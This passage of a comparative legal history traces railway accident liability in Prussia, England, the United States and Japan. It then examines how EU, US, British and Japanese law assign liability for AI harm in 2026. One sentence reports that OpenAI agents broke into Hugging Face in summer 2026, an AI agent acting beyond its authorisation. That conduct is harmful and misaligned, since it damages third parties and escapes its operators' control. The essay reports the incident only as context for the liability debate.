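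In 1931 parliament extended similar duties to outdoor work such as construction, quarrying and transport. A companion act created state insurance, chiefly for building contractors. In 1947 two further acts required employers in most industries to compensate workers regardless of fault and created compulsory state insurance to pay for it. Unlike German workers after 1884, Japanese workers kept the right to sue a negligent employer for losses the insurance did not cover.

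Parliament also passed a strict liability rule for damage by mines in 1939, and the Mining Act of 1950 kept it as article 109. The rule covers harm from digging, waste water, heaps of waste rock or slag, and smoke. The holder of the mining right at the time of the damage must pay, or the last holder if the right has expired. Tokumoto (1981), in *いわゆる無過失責任の一場合*, finds that the rule grew mainly from the payments that mining companies customarily made to people they had harmed, such as farmers whose land had subsided. In France, Germany and England, court decisions had played the larger part.

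Even with a statute, scholars argued about whether the liability was strict. Hirata Keikichi held that a mining company is always at fault, because it knows that mining damages land, and that the act merely spares victims from having to prove it. Tokumoto replies that the company foresees damage only in general, since it cannot tell when or where the ground will sink, and that the only sure way to prevent the damage is to stop mining. Fault implies that somebody could and should have avoided the harm, which he thinks is not true here. He says the same of railway and aircraft accidents, so his argument also counts against the proposals of Funahashi and Nakayama to treat a railway as permanently at fault.

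The label matters in practice because, if the act only presumed fault, a company might try to prove that it had been careful. The list of activities also omits open-cast mining, leaks from oil wells and exploratory drilling, so Tokumoto has to argue that these are similar enough to count.

### The village derailment in Japan

Put the invented derailment in Japan in 1930, with the cause still unknown.

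The passenger with the broken leg will probably win, because the Commercial Code requires the railway to prove that everyone took care, which it cannot do without knowing what happened. If the railway proves that the rail had a flaw that no inspection could have found, he loses under that rule. He could then rely on article 717 of the Civil Code, because a rail is part of a structure on land. Most scholars at the time thought that the article made an owner liable regardless of fault, but no established case law applied it to a derailment.

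The pedestrian has no contract with the railway, so she has to prove her case. If the switchman made a mistake, article 715 makes the railway pay, and if the rail was defective, article 717 arguably does. Since it must have been one or the other, she has a good argument that the railway is liable either way, though it is uncertain whether a court in 1930 would have accepted it.

The brakeman can use the same argument, because he faces no fellow-servant rule. The Factory Act does not help him, since he works on a train. After 1947 the state insurance would pay him without proof of fault, and he could still sue for the rest of his losses.

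The farmer is in the weakest position. An act of 1899 excludes liability under article 709 for accidental fires unless the person responsible was grossly negligent. Legislators wanted to protect people in wooden towns, where one careless moment could burn down a district, but the act was not limited to households. The farmer would have to show that the railway had been grossly negligent about sparks, which is more than an English farmer had to prove. Shimizu could claim for a tree he said smoke had killed, but he might have got nothing if a spark had burned it down.

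## The four countries compared on speed, payment to victims and safety

The table shows how long after each country's first steam railway each kind of victim waited for a rule requiring compensation even when nobody had been careless. "Never" means not by 1971, the year of the latest change in the table. For example, a Prussian farmer whose wheat caught fire from an engine spark had a claim, at least on paper, from the week the first line opened, while a Japanese farmer with the same loss might have got nothing.

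| Victim | Prussia and Germany (from 1838) | England (from 1825) | United States (from 1830) | Japan (from 1872) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | 0 years, or 31 for those who signed a waiver | never | never, as a general rule | never |
| Bystander at a level crossing | 0 years | never | never, as a general rule | 79 to 99 years, at defective crossings only |
| Neighbour with burned crops | 0 years, but most claims failed | 80 years, up to £100 | 10 years in Massachusetts, 57 in Missouri, never in some states | never |
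| Railway worker | 0 years, or 31 for those who signed a waiver | 72 years | never on interstate lines | 59 years at the earliest |
| Factory worker | 46 years | 72 years | 80 to 118 years, depending on the state | 39 years |

Each wait is counted up to the date of a statute or court ruling, so the first payments came later. Rules that only presumed the railway was at fault are not counted. If they were, the wait would be 27 years for Japanese passengers and nine years for Maryland farmers.

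### Speed depended on the victim

The wait for compensation without proof of fault varied as much between types of victim as between countries. In England workers waited 72 years for such a rule and farmers 80, while passengers never got one. In Germany the courts let a brakeman use the act of 1838, but factory workers had to wait until 1884.

Prussia did worse than its zeros suggest. Its act imposed strict liability from the start, but the ban on waivers came 31 years later. Until 1900, 62 years after the act, injured people who had been slightly careless lost their whole claim.

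In England and the United States, the victims judges had treated worst often ended up with the more generous rule. Passengers could usually win under negligence, because a derailment was evidence of carelessness, so there was probably little pressure to give them more. Workers, who could win almost nothing, eventually got payment regardless of fault. The exception is American interstate railwaymen, who gained a workable negligence claim under the federal act of 1908 and have never moved to workers' compensation. This supports the view that a partial reform can remove the pressure for a fuller one, though the British act of 1880 did not, perhaps because it paid so few people.

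Measuring speed from each country's first railway favours latecomers such as Japan, which could study other countries' laws before it had a railway accident. The first compensation laws for factory workers are much closer together when compared by calendar year: Germany in 1884, Britain in 1897, New York in 1910 and Japan in 1911. The countries had very different railway histories but acted within 27 years of each other, which suggests that they were copying.

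### What a poor claimant had to do

The law reports are a poor guide to which railway accident victims could use the liability rules. Oliphant (2014), in *Tort Law, Risk, and Technological Innovation in England*, notes that the reported English railway cases mostly concern passengers, although more than half of the casualties were railway workers. Both the law and the social attitudes of the time discouraged workers from suing.

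Proof was the largest obstacle for victims. A Prussian passenger had to show only that the train had injured him. An English passenger could often rely on the crash itself as evidence of negligence. A German miner under the 1871 act needed evidence that a manager was at fault, and his witnesses usually worked for the same employer. Japanese victims could use the prosecutor's evidence, but only if someone appeared to have committed a crime.

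The time and cost of suing excluded many of the rest. Shimizu's case over the pine tree took more than eight years and left him poorer. Maryland addressed this problem with a simple procedure for small claims, and Britain with an 1897 rule that a worker who sued and lost could still get the fixed payment. Neither reform changed what counts as fault, but for someone with no savings such rules may matter as much as the standard of care.

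Only workers had to fear dismissal for claiming, and German insurance probably reduced that fear unintentionally. The group tariff that weakened a firm's reason to prevent accidents also weakened its reason to punish workers who claimed. Experience rating strengthens both reasons, because a firm whose premium rises after each claim can save money by covering its gear wheels and also by discouraging reports.

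Nearly everywhere, workers' compensation meant that more victims received something, which is not the same as each victim receiving more. Under American negligence law, about half the bereaved families received anything, typically a year's income, so the average across all of them was roughly half a year's. The British act of 1897 entitled every family that had depended wholly on the dead man to three years of his earnings. The German act entitled a widow with three young children to 60 per cent of her husband's earnings each year. Her payments would pass the British total after five years, if she did not remarry and the children were still under 15.

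Compensation schemes could also reduce what an individual received, as they did for German railwaymen who could have claimed their full lost earnings under the 1871 act. Japan avoided this after 1947 by letting workers collect the insurance and still sue a negligent employer for the rest of their losses.

Comparing these promises as shares of a worker's wage is reasonable, but comparing what people received is much harder. The American figure of one half refers to families of the dead, while the English insurer's figure of about 12 payments per 100 reported accidents covers every kind of injury, most of them presumably minor. The two figures therefore don't show that American employers were four times as generous as English ones. The best evidence on amounts comes from the United States, where Fishback and Kantor could compare payments before and after the change.

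### The Prussian figures of 1898

In January 1898 the Prussian Minister of Public Works presented a report on railway safety to the Prussian parliament. It purported to show that English railways killed passengers at twice the Prussian rate and injured them at more than five times the Prussian rate. That April, H. E. Kearley, MP for Devonport, asked the President of the Board of Trade whether this was accurate and what he would do about it.

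In his full reply, recorded in Hansard, the President said that he knew of the report and that careful inquiries had followed. He did not wish to express "any doubt as to the accuracy of the Prussian figures". But it seemed clear to him that the comparison with British railways could not be supported, so he did not accept the report as an accurate account of the two countries. He gave no figures of his own and did not say what was wrong with the comparison.

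Even if the Prussian minister's figures were right, state ownership would be a serious rival to strict liability as an explanation for Prussia's record. By 1898 the state owned most of the kingdom's railways, so the minister was comparing his own trains with those of private companies abroad. He could also order signals and brakes for his lines, whereas the Board of Trade could only recommend them until 1889.

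Another Prussian minister made a similar comparison with the United States. According to an American newspaper report, *Comparison Between America and Prussia*, he told the budget committee of the Prussian parliament that derailments were three times as frequent in the United States as in Prussia. The same report mentions rising returns on the capital invested in Prussian railways, so he was also making a case that the state ran them well.

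The Board of Trade explained the difficulty better in 1914, when a member asked for figures from six countries. Its president replied that nobody could compare non-fatal accidents because nearly every country defined them differently (Hansard, 1914). Britain recorded a railway worker's injury if it kept him off work for one day. The United States required three days out of the ten after the accident, and Germany required 14 days. An English railway could therefore report many more injuries than a German one with the same accidents. These thresholds were for employees, so they do not by themselves explain the fivefold gap for passengers, but they show how much a definition can change the figures.

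Deaths are easier to count, and the Board supplied those for 1911:

| Killed in the movement of traffic | Passengers | Railway workers | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 106 | 390 | 359 | 855 |
| Germany | 115 | 563 | 337 | 1,015 |
| France | 26 | 407 | 421 | 854 |
| United States (1911–12) | 353 | 3,282 | 6,850 | 10,485 |

France's first column includes only passengers killed in train accidents, and those who died in other ways, such as falls, are among the "others". France's apparent fourfold advantage over Britain and Germany in passenger safety may therefore be exaggerated. Some countries also counted a death only if it happened within 24 hours of the accident. The British returns for 1841, which The Peel Web reprints, already sorted accidents by blame, with those beyond the passengers' control in one class and people hurt through "their own negligence or misconduct"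 in another.

The table also leaves out how many people travelled and how far. Suppose two countries each record 100 million journeys a year. In the first, the average journey is 10 miles and 10 passengers die. In the second, it is 30 miles and 20 die. The second country is twice as dangerous per journey, but the first is one and a half times as dangerous per mile. Traffic density also complicates the comparison, because more trains on the same track have more chances to collide, but block signalling is most likely to pay for itself on busy lines.

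The best-known British comparison with America appeared in *The Railway Magazine* in July 1903 and is reproduced in Farnworth's *Railway Statistics* (2024). It put an American passenger's chance of death or injury at close to eight times a British passenger's. Its author, Holt Schooling, pointed out that American journeys lasted longer, so passengers there were exposed to danger for more time.

Longer journeys may explain some of the eightfold gap between England and the United States, but probably not all of it. The two countries had much the same liability rule for passengers. If they could still differ this much, the twofold difference between Prussia and England is very weak evidence about the effect of strict liability.

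Comparing one country's figures over time is more reliable, though still difficult. According to Hansard, 490 British railway workers died in accidents involving moving vehicles in 1898. The figures in the 1914 answer were 390 for 1911 and 420 for 1913. The definitions appear to match, so deaths had probably fallen somewhat. But compensation began in 1897 and the railway safety act followed in 1900, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed.

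Japan cannot be included in the comparison for most of the period. Yoshida (2016), in *国有鉄道時代における鉄道事故の研究*, a doctoral thesis on accidents on Japan's national railways, reports that foreign employees kept most of the earliest records and that nearly all of these are missing. In 1922 the railway ministry started to count minor accidents, and the yearly total rose about 7.5 times. In 1968 the national railway stopped counting many minor events, such as a train stopping because somebody had put stones on the track.

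Yoshida also criticises the Japanese railway's crash investigations for concentrating on who had made the mistake and seldom reaching the conditions behind it. He does not blame the courts for this, but they were also asking who had made the mistake. Funahashi complained that judges could compensate victims only by condemning a railwayman. This may also have harmed safety, since employees who expect blame have a reason to say little.

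Careful statistical studies of liability and accidents have each covered a single country. Guinnane and Streb compared German insurance associations, and Chelius and Fishback compared American states. Ernst's and Martín-Casals's volumes compare legal rules across countries but do not measure injuries, and neither has a national report on Japan or the United States.

### Why the countries differed

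Martín-Casals warns against the theory that farming countries protected landowners and industrial countries protected railways. It fits the two most famous cases, since Prussia was mainly agricultural in 1838 and England was not, but a national balance of power cannot explain conflicting rulings on spark damage within a single country. He also finds that none of the solutions seems to have been meant as a subsidy, and that the railways expanded under all of them.

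The Italian cases he describes support the warning. In 1877 the appeal court in Florence made a railway pay a landowner because property was "sacred and inviolable" and a licence to run trains did not include a right to set the neighbours' land on fire. Courts in Naples and Bologna still ruled the same way in 1911 and 1914, but the case law reversed in 1915. England is also a problem for the theory, because landowners were well represented in Parliament throughout the century, yet farmers had to wait until 1905 for £100.

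Disasters explain the timing of laws better than their content. John Kleeberg, whom NPRI quotes, suggests that the new industries may have been safer than farming and that the novelty was "the mass accident and the publicity it engendered". Publicity about mass accidents cannot account for the Prussian act, which became law four days after the country's first railway opened. It does fit the mine explosions before 1871, although miners gained only a fault rule.

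One English disaster did change who paid. In 1852 a badly designed dam at Holmfirth in Yorkshire collapsed and killed 78 people. According to Oliphant, Parliament then authorised new reservoirs only if the builder accepted a duty to compensate victims of a breach. Another dam failed in 1864 and flooded Sheffield, killing at least 238. The historian Brian Simpson thinks these events influenced the judges who created strict liability in *Rylands v. Fletcher*, though Gary Schwartz criticised that account.

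Railway companies also needed authorising acts, so Parliament could have attached the same condition to theirs, but it did not. Perhaps a flood that drowns a town at night seems more obviously the builder's responsibility than railway deaths, which came one or two at a time and mostly among the company's own staff. The railways also probably had many more supporters in the Commons than the waterworks did.

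Organised workers influenced reform but seldom got what they asked for. British unions wanted workers to be able to sue on the same terms as the public, but workers received fixed payments instead. American railwaymen had long taken pride in facing danger as individuals. Williams-Searle describes how, towards the end of the nineteenth century, they began to campaign together for safety, compared their work to warfare and asked for federal pensions. They did not get them, but the federal act of 1908 gave them a legal position that other workers lacked, which partly explains why the United States still has a separate law for railway workers.

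Insurance influenced how much liability judges and legislators thought a defendant could bear. Brüggemeier uses insurance to explain *Ryan v. New York Central*, an 1866 case in which sparks set fire to a railway's woodpile and the fire spread to a neighbouring house. The homeowner lost even though the court accepted that the railway had been careless. Homeowners could already buy fire insurance, but liability insurance did not yet exist. Brüggemeier thinks that thirty years later the court would have asked which side could insure more easily. He adds that even in 1866 the railway could have passed the cost on to its customers, so the lack of liability insurance justified the decision less than it seemed to. He finds that in Germany, too, it made more sense for courts to make firms pay once the firms could insure.

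Legal doctrine did more to limit strict liability than to produce it. *Strict liability as a solution for risks associated to technological advance* quotes the German jurist Rudolf von Jhering's maxim "No wrong without fault", a view many scholars of his century shared. Such views help explain why German strict liability stayed in special statutes outside the Civil Code, but not why it existed. Savigny, who wrote the most famous exception to the fault principle, was as eminent as any of these scholars. In England, Justice Blackburn, who framed the strict liability rule in *Rylands*, said in the same case that people who use a highway, or own property beside it, accept its unavoidable dangers. English strict liability therefore excluded ordinary traffic accidents from the start.

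*The Evolution of the German Tort Law in the Nineteenth Century* (Eckardt 2004) presents a more general theory, in which legal change has two causes. New technology imposes losses on people who do not profit from it, and inventive individuals devise rules to deal with those losses. Lawmakers then test, correct and copy these rules.

Eckardt's *Explaining Legal Change from an Evolutionary Economics Perspective* describes a process in which somebody first has to persuade others that a problem exists, then define its cause and propose solutions. Bargaining and voting follow, and officials and courts change the rule again when they apply it. In the usual economic model of politics, by contrast, politicians choose from a fixed list of options according to which groups press hardest. Judge-made law develops through individual lawsuits, so it depends on who can afford to sue.

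The theory fits the record in several places. Accidents at work were common long before 1880, but Bismarck and Chamberlain redefined them as a matter of insurance while most of their opponents were still arguing about the burden of proof. The Prussian courts rewrote section 25 as they applied it. But inventiveness can explain almost any outcome after the fact, and the theory does not predict that Prussia would act in 1838 and England would not.

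Copying between countries is easier to document. The Verein für Socialpolitik's 1880 volume gave German reformers reports on employers' liability in Austria, England, Belgium, the Netherlands, France, Switzerland and the United States. Moses (2019) calls Germany's 1884 insurance law the first major law to address the distress caused by workplace injuries. According to the Center for Progressive Reform, an American research group, American experts went to Europe between 1909 and 1911 to study compensation systems, and their findings became the baselines for the American systems.

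Copying also limits what a comparison of four countries can show. If Britain and the United States acted partly because Germany had, their laws are not independent evidence that industrial accidents lead to compensation. The countries also differed in several ways at once, including who owned the railways, how the courts worked and how many workers could vote, so it is easier to rule out explanations than to confirm one.

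Japan is the hardest case for all of these theories to explain. Its lawmakers knew German law well but never adopted Germany's strict liability rule for railways. Japanese courts already made railways pay in many cases, so a statute would have added less, and after 1906 the government, which would have had to propose one, owned the main lines. But Prussia's state railways had operated under strict liability for decades, so state ownership cannot fully explain Japan's decision.

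## Who pays for harm done by AI in 2026

Lawmakers and judges are handling AI much as they handled railways, with a few special statutes and a good deal of reinterpretation of existing law. The table sorts the main measures.

| Measure | Route of change | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Liability Directive | special statute | proposed in 2022, withdrawn in 2025 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | special statute for all products, now including software | applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026 |
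| Lawsuits over chatbots, United States | interpretation | one important early ruling, in a case that later settled |
| California's AB 316 | special statute | in force since January 2026 |
| Legal statement on AI harm, England and Wales | interpretation | draft of January 2026 |
| AI Promotion Act, Japan | special statute without a liability rule | in force since 2025 |
| Ministry guidance on civil liability, Japan | interpretation | not binding on courts |
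| Self-driving cars in Germany, Britain and Japan | special statutes, two of them decades old | in force |

Suppose a woman asks a health app how much of her heart medicine to take. The app, which runs on another company's language model, tells her to take ten times the correct dose, and she ends up in hospital. The log shows the answer, but nobody can explain why the model produced it. The cause is unknown, as in the village derailment, but here several companies could have to pay.

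### The European proposal that failed

The European Commission proposed its AI Liability Directive in September 2022. It would have kept each country's fault rules and changed only the proof.

A court could have ordered a company to hand over evidence about a high-risk AI system, and presumed that the company had broken its duty of care if it refused. Once the claimant had established fault, the court could also have presumed that the fault caused the system's output. For other systems, this presumption would have applied only where the court thought the causal link excessively difficult to prove.

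This was much less than presumed fault. Maryland's railways had to prove their own care in 1839, but an AI company would normally have had little to rebut until someone showed it had been careless. The woman with the wrong dose would still have needed to prove, for example, that the company had skipped a required test. She would then have been spared the nearly impossible job of tracing the wrong answer back to the missing test.

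The European Commission withdrew its proposal for AI liability rules in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). In October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued about whether to revive it. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that Europe already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risks.

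The AI Act requires companies to take certain precautions and lets regulators fine them, but it gives an injured person no right to compensation. It is also not expected to take full effect until 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026.

### Software becomes a product

The EU did pass a broader law, Directive 2024/2853. It replaces a 1985 directive that makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were careful. Lawyers had long disagreed about whether the old rules covered software that came without a physical object. The new directive covers such software, including AI systems.

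The original text of Directive (EU) 2024/2853 applied to products marketed "after 9 December 2026", which would have left out anything launched on that day. In May 2026, the *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853 des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates* (2026), published in the Amtsblatt der Europäischen Union, changed the date to 8 December.

Each member state has to write the directive into its own law. The German government sent its bill to parliament in February 2026 (Bundesregierung, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). The Bundestag passed the reform in October (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Parliament had little room to change the substance, because the directive generally forbids stricter or looser national rules.

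Neither the directive nor the German bill defines software. The German government presents this as an advantage because it keeps the law open to new technology. The 1871 law also left "factory" undefined, and courts then spent years deciding whether the word covered breweries and brickworks. "Software" is probably a clearer word, but judges will still have to decide some of what it covers under the special statute.

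Under the German bill, the manufacturer is whoever develops the product, has someone else develop it, or sells it under its own name. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the manufacturer integrated the component or agreed to its integration. In the medicine case, the app company is the manufacturer, and the model developer may be liable as the maker of a component. If both are liable, the woman can claim the whole sum from either, and they settle the shares between themselves.

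A company also becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies somebody else's product without the original maker's consent and then markets it. It takes over the maker's liability, except for defects in parts it did not change. A firm that retrains a general model for a purpose its developer never considered could fall under this rule.

Developers who release open-source software outside any business activity are exempt, but a company that builds such software, including a free model, into a commercial app would remain liable for flaws in that software.

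If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the bill also makes the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative liable, and after them the companies that store and ship the product. A supplier becomes liable if it fails to name somebody further up the chain within a month, and the same can apply to an online marketplace. A clinic that only recommends the app is none of these, so the woman would have to prove the clinic was at fault.

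### What counts as a defect

A software maker pays only if its product was defective, meaning it lacked the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect, whereas a Prussian railway paid whenever its trains injured somebody, unless one of two defences applied.

When a court judges whether a product is defective, it has to consider the product's ability to keep learning, its effects in combination with other products, cybersecurity rules and the particular needs of its intended users. A manufacturer that can still send updates also remains responsible for flaws that appear after the sale, including those caused by a missing security update. Wagner's expert statement to the Bundestag lists this more dynamic concept of defect among the directive's main innovations. The release of a better version does not in itself prove that the previous one was defective.

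It is hard to decide how much safety people may expect from a chatbot that almost always answers correctly. Japanese judges faced a similar problem in level-crossing cases, and Nakayama thought the word "defect" hid the rule they were applying. If one dangerous answer makes a model defective, nearly every model is defective, and the word no longer limits liability. If one dangerous answer is not enough, the injured person has to show that the model errs more often, or more dangerously, than people may reasonably accept.

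The app company might also argue that a wrong answer is not a product defect. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about an Austrian newspaper that had advised readers to treat rheumatic pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and hurt her skin. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

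The comparison is not very convincing, because the newspaper's mistake came from its columnist, while the app's comes from the software. But no court has ruled on the argument under the new rules, because they do not apply until 9 December.

### Proof, step by step

The German bill gives the woman with the wrong dose several ways to deal with the unknown cause:

1. She presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court must then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as test records, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. It can protect trade secrets.
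2. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
3. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused it. A tenfold overdose is a good candidate for an obvious malfunction.
4. If the product was defective and the injury is typical of the defect, the court presumes that one caused the other.
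5. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult after disclosure, she only has to show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely.

The company can try to rebut each presumption. The manufacturer also escapes liability if nobody could have detected the defect given the state of science and technology at the relevant time, a defence that recalls the English case of the flawed carriage wheel.

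The law of 2026 excuses a company for a defect that science as a whole could not have detected, whereas the Prussian act of 1838 did not excuse even a hidden flaw in a rail. This defence could matter a lot for language models, whose developers often cannot predict a particular answer. But a company cannot rely on its own ignorance, and the test continues to apply for as long as the company controls the product. A developer that can still update its model must therefore keep up with research after launch.

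The presumption is linked to mandatory safety rules, so liability depends partly on the AI Act. A claimant who shows that a company broke one of the Act's safety requirements may gain the presumption, but only once that requirement is in force. A 2026 amendment postponed a central part of the Act.

Businesses object mostly to the rules on proof. In *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the German chambers of commerce (DIHK) asked parliament to keep the disclosure provisions procedurally fair. The European Justice Forum, a business group in Brussels, wants the Commission to issue guidance on the presumptions, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive*.

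The German government's estimates suggest that such claims will be rare. Nationwide, it expects disclosure to cost companies about 26,000 euros a year and the state courts about 35,000. Section 2 of the 1871 act also looked useful to victims, but six years later the Düsseldorf officials found that very few workers had sued.

### Money, companies and tests

The new rules cover death, bodily injury and medically recognised psychological harm. They also cover damage to property, unless people use it only for work, and damage to data that people do not use for work at all. They remove the old 500-euro deductible for property damage and the German ceiling on one manufacturer's total liability for personal injuries.

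Liability without fault does not cover purely financial losses. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks such as purchases on a user's behalf. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures somebody, but not if it wastes the customer's savings. ActuIA adds that JPMorgan, the American bank, leaves losses caused by an AI agent with the customer.

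Companies cannot claim under the directive either, because it protects only natural persons. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the incident helped to revive the European debate on liability. Hugging Face could not have used the new product rules and would have needed a contract, proof of fault or some other national rule. The withdrawn directive might have helped with such a claim.

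Harm during testing is another gap, because a manufacturer is not liable for a product it has neither marketed nor put into service. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, notes that recent incidents with AI agents have raised the question of who is responsible before commercial deployment. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, wants a new liability act that covers testing and development.

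The cut-off date also creates a temporary gap. The old act continues to govern every product that reached the market by 8 December 2026. If a company launches a model in November and updates it in January, a court may have to decide whether the updated model is a new product, which will probably depend on how substantial the update is.

### Late and uneven national laws

Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's summer survey, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law. Twelve states, including Germany, had drafts, and seven more had taken first steps, including France, which had a working group. The firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

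Germany has since finished, but other countries have not. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria took comments on a draft until 12 November and that its parliament still had no government bill on 4 December. Januschewsky, an Austrian communications consultant who is about to release an app, thinks the new liability rules matter more to small software firms than the AI Act does. This is believable because a small firm may never build a high-risk system but can easily ship a faulty update.

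If a country misses the deadline, its old law still applies. EU directives do not normally impose duties on private companies until a state has enacted them. An Austrian injured by an app in January would have to sue under the existing act and ask the judge to read "product" as broadly as the directive does. She might also try to claim damages from the state for the delay.

National laws will still differ once every state has passed one. The directive lets states drop the defence that nobody could have detected the defect, and Finland will continue to do without it. Rules on compensation for pain and suffering remain national. Finland and Sweden plan to let victims qualify more easily for help with complex evidence, although the directive does not expressly allow this. Denmark wants to keep its rule that once a victim has proved the defect, the damage and the link between them, the distributor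 must prove that it did not make the product dangerous.

### American judges and chatbots

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, and judges first have to decide whether a chatbot is a product.

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, a chatbot service. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech.

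Courts can apply product liability to software without making publishers liable for what books contain, because they distinguish a product's design from the ideas it expresses. That distinction will be hard to apply to chatbots, because what a chatbot says is the main thing its designers design. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no appeal court will review the ruling in her case, and other judges can follow it or ignore it.

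The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They argued that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that the company was negligent and failed to warn users. OpenAI denied causing the death. It said that ChatGPT had repeatedly directed Raine to seek help and that he had broken the company's terms of use, which restrict use by minors and forbid bypassing safety measures.

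Nineteenth-century railway lawyers would have recognised this defence as contributory negligence combined with a condition on the ticket. It is weaker today, because the victim's fault usually reduces damages instead of defeating the claim, and because courts hesitate to hold a child to standard terms. It may still persuade a jury that the company did not cause the death. Several more families and users filed similar suits against OpenAI in California in November 2025.

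Claims based on negligence can fail early. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI in Georgia after a journalist received a false statement from ChatGPT that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a state judge rejected the claim without a trial. The journalist had not believed the statement, and the judge found no negligence by OpenAI, which had warned users that ChatGPT makes mistakes. The case involved no physical injury, so it is a poor guide to the claim over the wrong dose, but it shows that a warning can help a company under a fault rule.

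California's AB 316, a narrow statute in force since 1 January 2026, stops a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It rules out this defence before courts have widely accepted it. Defendants can still raise other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people, and claimants still have to prove a defect or negligence. AB 316 resembles section 8 of the Safety Appliance Act of 1893, which removed one defence for one kind of railway accident.

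A broader federal bill, the AI LEAD Act, would create a national product liability claim for AI systems. Senators Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025.

Other politicians in Washington want to limit what the states can do. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state's law, so the outcome depends on judges or Congress.

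Special statutes like AB 316 are the easiest targets for such a campaign because they name AI, unlike the general law that a judge applied in Garcia's case. In the 1880s and 1890s, by contrast, the Supreme Court upheld railway liability laws partly because they singled out one dangerous industry.

### Britain and Japan rely on existing law

Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987, which grew out of the old European directive, makes producers liable for defective goods without proof of negligence. Lawyers still disagree about whether a downloaded app counts as "goods". If it does not, someone harmed by an app's wrong dosage advice has to prove negligence. An English court may or may not infer negligence from the mistake itself, as courts once did from a derailment.

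The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers who clarify how English law applies to new technology, published a draft statement on AI harm in January 2026. Its starting point is that an AI system is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it, and a company that uses one is not liable for its wrongs in the way an employer is for an employee's. The company's liability instead depends on the ordinary rules, chiefly contract and negligence. The taskforce is confident that these rules can deal with harm done by AI.

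In a July 2025 discussion paper, the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, worried that some AI systems act so independently that no person would be at fault, leaving the victim without a claim. It raised the distant possibility of giving AI systems legal personality. The Commission has also taken on a review of product liability, which could settle how the law treats software.

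The two bodies disagree less than it seems, because the taskforce describes what the courts would probably do now, while the Commission asks whether victims would be paid as a result. The law can be clear and still leave victims unpaid. In 1850, for example, an English widow could learn from the law reports that she had no claim.

Japan passed its AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The act requires the government to draw up a national plan for AI and asks companies to cooperate, but it contains no fines for companies and no rule on compensation. Japanese courts will therefore use the Civil Code, as they did for trains.

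Japan's Product Liability Act of 1994 covers manufactured movable things, so it can apply to a robot with faulty software but probably not to software on its own. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry has been working since 2025 on guidance that explains how the Civil Code and the 1994 act apply when AI causes harm. The guidance does not bind judges, but it may shape what they regard as careful behaviour. However, Japanese courts repeatedly refused to treat the transport ministry's standards as the limit of a railway's duty.

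For the wrong dose, the Japanese claimant would have to show under article 709 that the app company was negligent. The precedents on drivers and crossings suggest that judges may set a high standard of care. But she would have no employee to blame, so she may be unable to rely on article 715, which helped so many railway victims.

### Cars that drive themselves

Self-driving cars fit existing law better than chatbots do, because legislators had already made somebody other than the careless driver pay.

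In Germany, the keeper of a car pays for the harm it does. The keeper is the person who runs the car on his own account, normally the owner. Under the Road Traffic Act, the successor to the car act of 1909, he is liable without fault, whoever or whatever was steering, unless force majeure caused the accident. Legislators kept this rule when they allowed automated cars in 2017 and driverless cars in 2021. They doubled the ceilings on damages for accidents in automated mode, to 10 million euros for personal injury and 2 million for property. They also required driverless cars to have a human technical supervisor, whom the keeper's insurance must cover.

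The new product liability law adds defendants besides the keeper. The German government gives the example of a car that crashes because its online navigation service suddenly fails, which makes the carmaker and the navigation provider liable alongside the keeper. The victim can still claim from the keeper's motor insurer, which may recover the money from the other two. An injured pedestrian therefore does not have to prove anything about software. That task falls to the insurer, which has its own experts.

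Germany's strict liability for vehicle keepers still did not cover electric scooters, so a pedestrian injured by a robot taxi had a simpler claim than one injured by a scooter. According to *Regelung für Schadensersatzansprüche bei Unfällen mit E-Rollern* (Hausding, 2026), the Bundestag was due to vote in July 2026 on a bill to extend strict liability to scooters.

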